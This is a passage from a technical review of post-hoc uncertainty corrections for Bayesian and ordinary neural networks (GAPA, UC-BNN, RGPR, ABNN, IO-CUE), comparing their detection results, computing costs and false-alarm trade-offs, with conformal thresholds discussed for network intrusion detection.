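| GAPA | 4.946 | 3.470 | 3.112 | 18.068 | 4.663 | 4.035 |

GAPA had the best NLL on every dataset, though its lead over VaLLA was small except on taxis. Its CRPS on taxis was worse than the original network's. The 2025 variant with learned settings had scored 3.552 there, so fixing the settings in advance may worsen results. GAPA also used a small extra network, trained to predict the noise for each input, so the GPs may not account for all of the improvement in NLL.

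### Results for classification

For classification, the 2026 paper trained small tanh networks on MNIST digits and on clothing images, and used each dataset as the unfamiliar data for the other. It scored the images by total entropy and by epistemic uncertainty. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Digits familiar: entropy | Epistemic | Clothing familiar: entropy | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.938 |
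| Laplace, some correlations kept | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.970 |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing points | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.970 |
| DDU | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.983 |
| GAPA, diagonal version | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.993 |

A slower version of GAPA did slightly better still on all four measures, but the Laplace approximation was still narrowly ahead in the first column. GAPA was also worse calibrated than the original network on familiar digits, with an ECE of 1.6% against 0.5%. A second table, which should contain the same results with standard deviations, gives an ECE of 4.9% for GAPA, so it is unclear how much worse its calibration is, though the detection results for digits are similar in both tables.

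The position of the GP layer affects this trade-off. In a four-layer network, a GP in the third layer gave an NLL of 0.068 on digits and an AUROC of 0.933. Moving it to the fourth layer raised the AUROC to 0.951 but worsened the NLL to 0.117.

On CIFAR-10, the 2026 paper applied GAPA to four pre-trained residual networks of increasing depth and used SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar data.

| Method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 |
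|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.876 | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| VaLLA | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| GAPA | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.953 |

GAPA improved on the original network in all four cases, but its AUROC was lower than VaLLA's in three of them. VaLLA also had the better NLL in all four, for example 0.188 against GAPA's 0.230 on ResNet-56. GAPA's advantage here is that it comes close to VaLLA with far less computation.

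### Segmentation and language models

The 2026 paper tested GAPA on outputs too large for most Laplace methods, using a network that outlines pets in photographs. The GPs acted on a compressed vector of 64 values in the middle of the network. In three example images, the uncertainty was highest where the network had misplaced the outline. The paper gives no scores or comparisons with other methods for this test, so it shows only that GAPA runs on such outputs and can produce plausible uncertainty maps.

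The language experiment used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights. The researchers stored about 12 million vectors that the model computed while processing Wikipedia text, then tested whether GAPA's epistemic uncertainty could distinguish other Wikipedia passages from general web text. With more than roughly 1,000 inducing points, GAPA did better than temperature scaling, even when the temperature was chosen to give the best result on the test data. A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance, apparently because its curvature estimate was close to zero.

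However, the 2026 paper acknowledges that the web text was probably familiar to LLaMA and unfamiliar only relative to the stored vectors. GAPA may therefore have raised the uncertainty on text that the model handles well. The result is useful for identifying where a text came from, but it is weak evidence that the uncertainty reflects gaps in what the model learned. The same could happen with an intrusion detector if an engineer stored vectors from only part of its training traffic.

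### The far limit and realistic changes

GAPA has no counterpart to RGPR's guarantee, and its RBF kernel makes one harder to obtain. The variance GAPA adds to a unit never exceeds the prior variance. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, later layers multiply this variance by fixed weights and slopes of at most 1, so the variance of each logit is also bounded, but the logits themselves can grow without limit.

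If the added variance levels off at 10 and the logit is $2t$, the confidence is 0.71 at $t=1$, 0.989 at $t=5$ and 0.9999 at $t=10$. The recalibrated network therefore becomes overconfident on very distant inputs, like an ordinary network, whereas the confidence of the BNN in the earlier example stayed at 0.96. Total entropy and epistemic uncertainty also fall towards zero. A detector could avoid the problem by using the added variance as its score, since that stays high. The problem was unlikely to appear in the experiments, because pixel values have a maximum and the networks for digits and clothing used tanh, whose output is bounded.

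For network traffic, both kinds of input matter. A faulty or malicious flow might have a byte count thousands of times higher than any in training, and RGPR's guarantee is relevant there. For a ransomware flow with ordinary values in every field, performance on unfamiliar data that resemble the training data is better evidence. RGPR barely helped on such data in tests with photographs. GAPA's main image tests provide little evidence about this case because they used pairs of datasets that look quite different, such as digits and clothing. These papers report no results on traffic for either method.

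One could add RGPR's cubic variance to GAPA's, so that GAPA provides most of the variance at moderate distances and the cubic term provides most of it farther out. The result would still depend heavily on the strength of the cubic term. With a total variance of $10+0.01t^3$, confidence is above 0.99 at $t=10$ and falls to 0.73 only at $t=1{,}000$. With $10+t^3$, confidence is already 0.73 at $t=10$. But a term that strong could also lower confidence on familiar inputs, as RGPR did on CIFAR-10 after tuning with noise images.

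## Computing cost and required access to the model

An intrusion detector has to keep up with the traffic it monitors, so a correction that improves detection is of little use if it is too slow. An engineer obtains the BNN and fits the correction only once, but the detector has to run both on every new flow.

### The cost of one flow

With 40 input fields, two hidden layers of 64 units and seven outputs, one pass through a network like Talpini and colleagues' takes 40 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 7 = 7,104 multiplications. Their BNN makes ten passes per flow, which takes about 71,000 multiplications. Thirty passes would take about 213,000.

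UC-BNN then computes one Mahalanobis distance. With 64 features, this takes 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 multiplications, which adds 6% to the computation for ten passes and 2% for 30. The extra linear layer for the skip connections adds more than the distance does, about 41,000 multiplications over ten passes, and brings each pass to 11,200.

RGPR, the infinite-feature extension, adds even less computation. Cubing the 40 inputs and 128 hidden values takes 336 multiplications per pass, or about 3,400 for ten passes. This is consistent with Kristiadi and colleagues' description of the method as requiring little computation.

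Talpini and colleagues claim in their preprint that UC-BNN adds no substantial computational overhead. The journal version gives rough timings on an eight-core workstation. The BNN and UC-BNN took about 20 microseconds per flow, an ordinary network about 2, and a random forest about 1. Talpini and colleagues attribute the tenfold difference between the networks to the ten passes. They give one figure for both Bayesian networks, so the timings don't show whether the distance adds only 6%, but they suggest that repeated sampling takes most of the time. At 20 microseconds per flow, the workstation could process about 50,000 flows per second.

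Training a BNN of this size takes little time. On CIC-IDS2017, it took about 250 seconds, compared with 200 for the ordinary network. Fitting the correction takes a similar time, since ten passes over ten million flows at 20 microseconds per flow take 200 seconds. The robust covariance estimate adds time because it repeats the calculation on many subsets of the data.

The journal version warns that the covariance matrix may become impractical with more than about 1,000 features. This seems cautious for an ordinary covariance matrix. Inverting a matrix of that size takes roughly a billion operations, a modest number for a modern processor, and Müller and Hein used Mahalanobis distances on image networks with about that many features.

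### Searching the training data

DAP calibration needs the distance to the nearest training point, and finding it can require far more computation than the sampling. NF-ToN-IoT-v2 has on the order of ten million flows. Comparing a new feature vector with ten million stored ones takes 640 million multiplications, about 9,000 times as many as ten passes through the network. At the speed implied by Talpini and colleagues' timings, the search would take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so the workstation could process only five to ten flows per second. The stored vectors would fill 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

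An approximate search is much faster because it divides the stored vectors into clusters and examines only the clusters closest to the new input. With 4,000 clusters of 2,500 flows each, the search compares the input with every cluster centre and then with the flows in the ten nearest clusters. This takes about 1.9 million multiplications, which is still 26 times as many as ten passes require.

This search can miss the true nearest neighbour if that neighbour is in a cluster the search skipped. The resulting distance is then too large, which can cause a false positive but can't make an unfamiliar flow look familiar. Some search methods also compress the stored vectors to save memory, which can make the distance too large or too small.

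Another option is to keep only a random sample of the training flows. With 10,000 flows, an exact search takes 640,000 multiplications and the vectors fill 2.6 megabytes. But if 500 harmless training flows came from one unusual device, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none of them. New flows from that device would then seem unfamiliar.

Distances also grow everywhere else, by an amount that depends on how many dimensions the feature vectors fill locally. Keeping one flow in a thousand makes the typical distance to the nearest neighbour about 4 times larger in five dimensions and 1.4 times larger in twenty. Detommaso and colleagues require the distance to be zero on the training set, but it is no longer zero for the flows left out. An engineer can partly compensate by using the same reduced set to fit $\phi$, the strength of the correction, but this won't restore a missing group of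 flows.

Cluster centres can represent the data better than a random sample of the same size. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* found in its language-model experiment that GAPA detected unfamiliar text better with k-means centres than with randomly chosen points.

### The four corrections compared

GAPA needs only one pass through the network, but it also solves a small system of equations. For a layer with 64 units, computing the distances between 50 neighbouring points takes about 78,000 multiplications, and solving the system takes about 21,000. GAPA solves the system once for the whole layer because all its units use the same length scale. Even without counting the neighbour search, GAPA would need more multiplications than the ten passes of this small BNN. Single-pass methods save more when each pass requires more computation.

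The table gives approximate costs for the intrusion detection network. The number of passes is the number used in each method's own experiments.

| | UC-BNN | DAP calibration | RGPR | GAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the correction | Passes over the training set, then one covariance matrix | Distances and predictions for a few chosen inputs, then a search for one number | Tuning one strength per layer on validation data | One pass over the training set, then k-means |
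| Extra multiplications per flow | 4,160 | 640 million with exact search | 3,400 | 100,000 plus the neighbour search |
| Extra numbers to store | 4,160 | 640 million | A few hundred | 64 per inducing point |
| Forward passes | 10 | 20 or 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Needs the weights | To sample networks | To sample networks and compute their norms | To sample networks | To pass variance forward |
| Needs hidden values | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the input term | Yes |
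| Needs training data | For fitting | For fitting and every prediction | For centring and scaling | For fitting, then only the inducing points |
| Needs out-of-distribution examples | No | Optional | Optional | No |

Of the corrections, UC-BNN and RGPR add the least computation to a BNN that already makes ten passes. UC-BNN as tested needs skip connections. DAP calibration and RGPR usually need labelled validation data.

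The GAPA paper names memory as the method's main limitation. The 12 million vectors from its language-model experiment would fill 74 gigabytes, at 3,072 values per vector and two bytes per value. Reducing them to 100,000 inducing points would require 0.6 gigabytes for each layer with a Gaussian process. For the intrusion detector, 10,000 inducing points would fill 2.6 megabytes at four bytes per value.

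### Measured times

No study has timed all four corrections on the same hardware, but the GAPA paper compares GAPA with several other methods. The table lists times in seconds for the small MNIST network and for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. A dash means the paper gives no time.

| Method | MNIST: fitting | MNIST: testing | ResNet-56: fitting | ResNet-56: testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 1.24 | – | 0.95 |
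| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 4.3 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | – | 11.9 | – | – |
| DDU | 202 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Laplace, some correlations kept | 130 | 2.85 | 71 | 4.13 |
| Last-layer Laplace, some correlations kept | 31 | 17.6 | 62 | 2.18 |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing points | 3,430 | 18.3 | 26,300 | 364 |
| GAPA, diagonal version | 92 | 2.05 | 10 | 3.30 |

On MNIST, the ensemble took nearly ten times as long as the original network at test time, while GAPA took 1.7 times as long. On ResNet-56, a larger network, GAPA took 3.5 times as long as the original. VaLLA detected unfamiliar images slightly better than GAPA on this network, but it took more than seven hours to fit and 110 times as long as the original network at test time.

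Small differences in this table may reflect the software more than the methods. For example, last-layer Laplace took six times as long on MNIST as the version that covers all layers, although it should need less computation. The paper also marks the DDU results as estimates.

### Making sampling cheaper

Sampling fewer networks is the simplest way to reduce computation, but it can miss rare disagreement. In the earlier two-class example, 2.3% of the sampled networks predicted the other class far from the data. Ten samples contain none of these networks 79% of the time, and 30 samples contain none 50% of the time. With too few samples, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of a distant input may be almost zero by chance.

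A last-layer method treats only the final weights as random, so the hidden layers need to run only once. For the intrusion network, the hidden layers take 6,656 multiplications and each sample of the last layer takes 448. Ten samples then take about 11,000 multiplications, instead of 71,000 when every layer is sampled. UC-BNN's distance would add 37% to this smaller total, a larger share than it adds to the 71,000. The feature vector would also be the same for every sample, so it would not need to be averaged.

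A last-layer method does not account for uncertainty about the earlier weights. In *Make Me a BNN* (2024), Franchi, Laurent and colleagues also criticize it for using only the final features, since signs of unfamiliar data often appear in earlier layers.

DDU does not sample networks. For seven classes, it needs one pass and seven Mahalanobis distances, or about 36,000 multiplications, half as many as the ten-pass BNN. But it does not measure the disagreement between sampled networks, which seemed to help UC-BNN on the first traffic dataset.

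### Converting a trained network into a BNN

For a large network, obtaining the BNN can be harder than recalibrating it. Franchi and colleagues argue that variational training is unstable at that scale. They propose converting an ordinary trained network into a BNN instead, using a method called ABNN (Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network).

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which centre and rescale the signal $h$ in each unit, then multiply it by a learned factor $\gamma$ and add a learned constant $\beta$. ABNN adds random noise to the factor:

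$$\frac{h-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\,\gamma(1+\epsilon)+\beta,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the layer uses to rescale the signal. An engineer then trains only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for a few more epochs. Franchi and colleagues repeat this step to produce three or four versions of the network, each time giving extra weight to a different random set of classes so that the versions differ.

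Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took 1.7 hours for the ordinary network, 2.0 hours for ABNN and 6.8 hours for a deep ensemble. (The paper says the ensemble has three members, but 6.8 hours matches four members at 1.7 hours each.) With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.919 for the ordinary network, 0.939 for ABNN and 0.947 for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ABNN had the highest AUROC, at 0.820, compared with 0.779 for the ordinary network and 0.808 for the ensemble.

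ABNN still needs repeated passes for each prediction. In these tests it took nine, because it averaged three noise samples from each of three versions. The standard deviation of its results across training runs was also about five times that of an ordinary network.

The noise is also a fairly crude substitute for a posterior, because the standard deviation of $\epsilon$ is always 1, no matter how much information the training data contain about a unit.

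Talpini and colleagues' ordinary network has normalisation layers, so one could convert it this way and then add a distance term. Franchi and colleagues tested only on images, so it is unknown how well this would work on traffic.

### When only the inputs and outputs are available

All four corrections in the table need access to the inside of the network, which a company that buys a finished detector may not have. IO-CUE, the method in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, doesn't need this access because the second network described earlier uses only the first network's inputs and outputs. Fitting took between a few minutes and two hours on one high-end graphics processor (an Nvidia H100). The second network should be about as complex as the first, so a prediction takes roughly twice as much computation as before.

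The main experiment used a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. On familiar photographs, IO-CUE's uncertainty tracked the actual errors better than that of a five-network ensemble, with a rank correlation of 0.53 against 0.40. But IO-CUE was much worse than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. When the researchers flipped the photographs horizontally, it distinguished them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. It did slightly better on street scenes, but still far worse than the ensemble.

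Detection improved markedly on both the flipped photographs and the street scenes when the researchers blurred some of the photographs and changed their colours while fitting the second network. In another test, adding flipped photographs to the fitting data raised the AUROC on street scenes from about 0.6 to 0.99. More varied data probably helps because altered images make the first network fail in more ways, so the second network learns more about what those failures look like.

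IO-CUE works only for regression so far, and its best results came from highly structured outputs, such as a depth value for every pixel. A traffic classifier's seven probabilities provide much less information. An operator without access to the hidden layers could instead measure the Mahalanobis distance on the 40 flow fields, which takes only 1,640 multiplications but has the drawbacks of any distance on raw inputs.

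## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Talpini and colleagues present UC-BNN as a way to reduce false alarms, which is surprising because the method only adds uncertainty and the detector raises an alarm when uncertainty is high. Whether false alarms rise or fall depends on where the operator sets the threshold afterwards.

### What the correction does at a fixed threshold

Let $S(x)$ be the BNN's uncertainty about a flow $x$, $\delta(x)\ge 0$ the correction and $\tau$ the threshold. The corrected system flags the flow if $S(x)+\delta(x)>\tau$. It still flags every flow with $S(x)>\tau$, so at a fixed threshold the correction cannot lower the FPR or the TPR.

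The increase in false alarms has an upper limit because UC-BNN's correction is zero up to the cut-off $D$, the 99.5th percentile of the distances of known validation flows. Only familiar flows beyond $D$ can change from unflagged to flagged, and they make up 0.5% of the validation set. If live familiar traffic resembles that set, the FPR rises by at most 0.5 percentage points. Talpini and colleagues' validation set has about 3.4 million flows, so roughly 17,000 lie beyond $D$ and the 0.5% estimate is precise. With only 1,000 validation flows, about five would lie beyond $D$, and the true share of familiar traffic beyond it could easily be 0.3% or 0.7%.

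The actual increase should be smaller, because the correction starts from zero at $D$. With a threshold of 0.2 nats, a familiar flow with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.04 nats causes a false alarm only if it lies beyond $1.16D$. This limit doesn't apply to DAP calibration, RGPR or GAPA, which have no cut-off and can change the uncertainty of almost any new flow.

In the following invented example, the correction adds 1 nat of uncertainty to 0.5% of familiar flows and 40% of novel attacks, whatever their original uncertainty.

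| Threshold (nats) | FPR before | TPR before | FPR after | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0% | 60% | 5.5% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 45% | 2.5% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 30% | 1.5% | 58% |

Both rates rise in every row. But an operator who was satisfied with 60% detection at a threshold of 0.2 can now raise the threshold to 0.6, which gives almost the same detection rate and an FPR of 1.5% instead of 5%. The correction can reduce false alarms this way only because it affects a much larger share of attacks than of familiar flows.

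Talpini and colleagues' results are consistent with such a reduction. With three attacks withheld, UC-BNN raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91. The average FPR over all detection rates is 1 minus the AUROC, so it fell from 16% to 9%, although the new architecture may account for part of this drop.

In practice, an operator can't hold the detection rate constant, because nobody has examples of future attacks to measure it on. Holding the FPR constant is much easier because familiar traffic is plentiful, and Talpini and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from known traffic patterns. The operator then detects more attacks rather than getting fewer false alarms. In the table, raising the threshold slightly above 0.2 would bring the FPR back to 5%, and the operator would catch about 75% of the attacks instead of 60%.

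### Moving the distance cut-off

The choice of $D$ also trades one error for the other. Suppose the 64 features of familiar flows are exactly Gaussian, and a new attack has the same spread but is centred at a Mahalanobis distance of 6 from the familiar mean. These are the approximate shares of flows beyond $D$:

| Percentile used for $D$ | $D$ | Familiar flows beyond $D$ | Attack flows beyond $D$ |
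|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 9.1 | 5% | 84% |
| 99th | 9.7 | 1% | 64% |
| 99.5th | 9.8 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 99.9th | 10.2 | 0.1% | 37% |

Raising the cut-off from the 99.5th to the 99.9th percentile spares four-fifths of the familiar flows that would otherwise be corrected, but it also leaves out a third of the attack flows. Lowering it to the 95th percentile includes most of the attack, but also ten times as many familiar flows as the 99.5th.

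A flow beyond the cut-off $D$ raises an alarm only if its uncertainty also exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Most of the attack flows in this example lie just beyond the cut-off, where UC-BNN adds very little uncertainty. At a distance of 10.5, with $D$ at the 99.5th percentile, the correction is 0.06 nats. An operator who wants to catch attacks this close to familiar traffic would need to lower both the threshold and the cut-off, and accept the false alarms that each change causes.

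### Why a low false positive rate can still mean too many alarms

Novel attacks are rare, so even a small FPR can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If a share $\pi$ of all flows belongs to novel attacks, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 2000. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them from novel attacks, and the detector catches 80 of those 100. The last column is calculated at one minute of an analyst's time per alarm.

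| FPR | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true | Analyst hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 0.04% | 3,300 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.16% | 830 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.6% | 85 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% | 3 |

Even at an FPR of 0.5%, more than 98% of alarms are false, and checking them would take about ten people working eight-hour days. A real detector would also do worse than the lower rows show, because it would catch fewer attacks at a lower FPR.

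The 0.5-point limit on UC-BNN's extra false alarms therefore looks less reassuring, since it allows up to 5,000 more a day. To reach an FPR of 0.1%, an operator has to set the threshold so high that most familiar flows beyond $D$ go unflagged.

Talpini and colleagues call 20% the maximum acceptable FPR, but an operator with this much traffic would need a far lower one. FPRs below 0.5% contribute only one-fortieth of the rescaled area. UC-BNN's score of 0.69 with three attacks withheld is compatible with any TPR from 0 to 71% at an FPR of 0.5%, so it gives almost no information about how the detector would perform there.

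With eight attacks withheld, UC-BNN took the lead only at an FPR of about 7%, which would mean 70,000 false alarms a day. A comparison at FPRs below 0.5% could come out differently and would need no new experiments. The test set has about as many familiar flows as the validation set in the three-attack test, so even an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to more than 3,000 flows.

Talpini and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of known to unknown flows. This makes detectors easier to compare, but it means that an operator can't work out from the AUROC how many alarms will be false.

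Software could group alarms that come from the same device within an hour, or run a slower second check on them, before an analyst sees them. If 5,000 false alarms came from 50 devices, the analyst might have only 50 cases to examine. But grouping helps only if the false alarms are concentrated in relatively few devices, and the published results don't show which devices produced them.

### False unknowns and false attacks

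An intrusion detector with an "unknown" output can raise two kinds of false alarm. The FPR measures false unknowns but not false attacks, which are harmless flows that the classifier labels as known attacks. False attacks also add to the workload.

There may be many of these mistakes. UC-BNN mislabels about 3.5% of known test flows. If one in ten of these errors were a benign flow labelled as an attack, about 1% of benign flows would be labelled as attacks, or nearly 10,000 a day in the example above. The distance correction does not change the label, so it can't correct these mistakes and can only replace some of them with "unknown".

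The consequences differ too. A false unknown may take an analyst a minute to check, whereas a false attack might cause the system to block a legitimate device automatically. When the system flags a known attack as unknown, an analyst still sees it, but an automatic response designed for that attack may not start.

Conversely, a novel attack that the detector doesn't flag as unknown may still raise an alarm. If the classifier labels ransomware as a denial-of-service attack, someone will probably investigate. A novel attack passes unnoticed only if it is labelled benign with low uncertainty. Talpini and colleagues don't report how the unflagged attacks were labelled, so the share that would have escaped attention may be smaller than their TPRs suggest.

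The number of false alarms also depends on the mix of familiar traffic. Only 36% of the known flows in the three-attack test are benign, while nearly all the traffic on a normal network is. If the detector flags 0.5% of known test flows and all of these are benign, it flags 1.4% of benign flows. The operator in the example would then get almost 14,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. If all the flagged flows are known attacks, the operator would get almost none. The same uncertainty applies to the 0.5-point limit on the correction. An operator should therefore estimate the FPR on a realistic mix of traffic, or separately for benign flows.

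### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to limit the FPR without assuming that scores follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. It works with any score, including UC-BNN's corrected uncertainty. The operator sets aside $n$ familiar flows, called the calibration set, and computes their scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$. For a new flow $x$, the conformal p-value is

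$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores}\ge S(x)}{n+1}$$

(Bates and colleagues give outliers low scores, so their inequality is reversed.) The system flags the flow if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen FPR.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new flow's score among the calibration scores. If the new flow is familiar and comes from the same source as the calibration flows, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, so the chance that it is one of the $k$ highest is $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

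With $n$ calibration flows, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score. For an FPR of 0.1%, this must be at most 0.001, so $n$ must be at least 999. With fewer calibration flows, the system could never flag anything at that level. With 999, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and with 9,999 it is the tenth highest.

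The cap in UC-BNN can also prevent alarms, because all flows that reach it have the same total uncertainty. If more than 0.1% of the calibration flows reach the cap, no new flow, however distant, can get a p-value of 0.001 or less. Scoring flows by epistemic uncertainty or by the distance itself would avoid most of these ties.

### What the guarantee leaves to chance

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that a large fraction of users with unlucky calibration sets may get FPRs that are consistently too high. If the scores are independent and have no ties, one can calculate how much the FPR varies, as the table shows for a target of 0.1%.

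| Calibration flows | Threshold | FPR that 95% of operators stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | Highest score | 0.30% |
| 9,999 | 10th highest | 0.16% |
| 99,999 | 100th highest | 0.12% |
| 999,999 | 1,000th highest | 0.11% |

With 999 calibration flows, 37% of operators would have an FPR above the target, and 5% would have one at least three times the target. A larger calibration set helps a lot, and familiar flows are easy to collect.

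The other remedy is a stricter threshold. With 9,999 calibration flows, using the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth gives at least 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%. The expected FPR is then 0.05%, so the operator gives up some detection. Bates and colleagues develop a stronger version that holds for all thresholds at once, and find that it sometimes reduces detection. Their method also gives an upper bound on the FPR of any outlier detector as a function of its threshold.

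Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are actually familiar, also addresses the base-rate problem directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ flows from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ flows. The value $q$ is the false discovery rate the operator will accept. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values even though they all depend on the same calibration set.

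For a million flows a day and $q=0.5$, flagging 80 flows would require all their p-values to be at most 0.00004, so the calibration set must contain at least 24,999 flows. The procedure doesn't improve the scores, so if familiar flows often look as unusual as attacks do, it will flag few flows or none. That may disappoint the operator, but it is less misleading than thousands of alarms of which 98% are false.

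Sharing one calibration set causes more trouble when an operator combines several p-values, for instance to test whether the traffic from a whole building is unusual. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but a shared calibration set makes them dependent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch of p-values is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% error rate has a rate of about 20.5%. The excess is negligible when the calibration set is much larger than the batch, and adjusting the threshold corrects it in other cases.

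### Separate data for each step

The calibration flows must not have influenced the score. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on conformal methods for generative design, states the two conditions for a valid p-value: the score function must be trained independently of the calibration data, and the calibration and test points must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

The distance threshold $D$ has to be set from validation flows rather than training flows. With DAP calibration, the distance is zero for every training input, so a threshold set from the training flows would also be zero, and the detector would flag practically every new flow. With UC-BNN the error would be smaller, but the network and the Gaussian are both fitted to the training flows, so new familiar flows tend to lie somewhat farther out than the training flows.

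The threshold $\tau$ then has to be calibrated on a separate set of flows, because UC-BNN's score depends on $D$, which depends on the validation flows. Calibrating $\tau$ on those same flows would break the first condition. The error would be tiny with millions of flows but might not be with a few hundred. Talpini and colleagues also used the validation set to choose the settings of their ordinary network, on which they based the BNN's architecture. They split their known flows into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves no separate calibration set. Half of the validation set would be enough, since it contains 1.7 million flows.

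The calibration scores must also come from the same procedure as the live scores. For example, if an engineer averages 30 sampled networks during calibration but only 10 in operation, the live scores vary more and the false-positive rate may exceed its target.

A random split makes false alarms look easier to control than they are on a real network. Flows from one device on one afternoon resemble each other, and a random split puts some of them in every set, so the calibration flows resemble the training flows more closely than next month's traffic will. Calibrating on flows from a later period than the training data gives a more realistic threshold.

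### Changes in normal traffic

Conformal guarantees and the 0.5-point limit both fail if familiar traffic changes after calibration. Suppose the FPR is 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms a day, and a new kind of camera begins to produce 1% of all flows. If the detector flags all the camera's traffic, the FPR rises to 1.1% and false alarms rise to about 11,000 a day.

A distance correction can make this worse by raising the uncertainty of camera flows that the BNN alone would have labelled correctly and with low uncertainty.

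*ConfHit* notes that versions of the conformal p-value exist for covariate shift. They give more weight to calibration flows of a kind that has become more common. If benign flows make up 36% of the calibration set but 99% of live traffic, each benign flow counts 2.75 times and each attack flow hardly at all. This can correct for a change in the mix of known traffic, but it can't help with the camera, because no calibration flow resembles the camera's traffic.

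The operator can instead recalibrate regularly on recent traffic, but then undetected attacks may enter the calibration set. With 9,999 calibration flows and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the ten highest scores all come from one undetected attack, the threshold is one of that attack's scores, and similar flows will mostly pass unnoticed. Attack flows often arrive in bursts, so this could happen even if attacks are rare overall. An analyst should check the highest-scoring flows before adding them to the calibration set.

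Even without any change in normal traffic, the guarantee limits only false alarms: an adversary may craft inputs that appear familiar.

### Updating the threshold with analysts' feedback

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, adjust the threshold while the detector is running. They call familiar inputs "positive", the reverse of the usage so far, so their false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts as familiar. In an intrusion detector, this is the share of novel attacks that it fails to flag. False alarms are a separate quantity, which the method also tries to keep low.

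They have a good reason to control the missed share. They note that in Open-OOD, a standard benchmark, thresholds chosen to accept 95% of familiar inputs also accept between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar ones. A threshold based on familiar data alone, including a conformal one, can't prevent this.

The method works as follows:

1. At first, an expert examines every input.
2. Once the system has a usable threshold, the expert examines every flagged input and a small random sample of the others.
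3. The system estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs that each possible threshold would miss. If it samples 1% of the unflagged inputs, each unfamiliar one found there counts as 100.
4. It computes an upper confidence limit for each estimate, and chooses the threshold with the fewest false alarms whose limit is still below the target, such as 5%.

The limits account for repeated checking, so with high probability the missed share stays below the target at all times if the data don't change. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that the method kept the missed share at or below 5% in experiments on synthetic data and image benchmarks.

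The method learns only from unfamiliar inputs, which are rare in intrusion detection. With a 5% target, 95% confidence and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the formula requires about 18,000 confirmed unfamiliar inputs before the system can adopt any threshold. In the stationary synthetic test, 20% of inputs were unfamiliar, so collecting that many would take about 90,000 inputs. In the network example, only 100 flows in a million are novel attacks, so collecting 18,000 would take half a year. An analyst would have to examine every flow until then, more than 180 million in all.

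The method handles drift in familiar traffic better than a conformal threshold does in one respect, because the threshold that misses 5% of unfamiliar inputs doesn't depend on what familiar inputs look like. The new camera would cause more false alarms but wouldn't make the detector miss more attacks. If the attacks themselves change, the guarantee no longer holds. For this case, Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a variant that shortens the time the detector spends missing more than the target share, and they test it with windows of different lengths.

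Controlling false alarms by feedback is much easier. Almost all flows are familiar, so an operator whose analysts check every alarm can estimate the FPR by dividing the day's false alarms by the day's flows. If 1,200 of a million flows cause false alarms, the FPR is 0.12%, and the operator can raise the threshold slightly. This requires no extra labels, and it would reveal the new camera within a day. The FPR doesn't measure missed attacks, though, and raising the threshold in response to the camera would make the detector miss more of them. It would be better to add the camera's traffic to the training data.

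### Operating points in other intrusion detection studies

Two other studies report detection at particular settings instead of an area below 20% FPR. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, use a neural network to compress the contents of each packet into 12 values and decision trees to classify the result. They withheld denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS-2017 and an attack called Slowloris from a newer dataset, ACI-IoT-2023.

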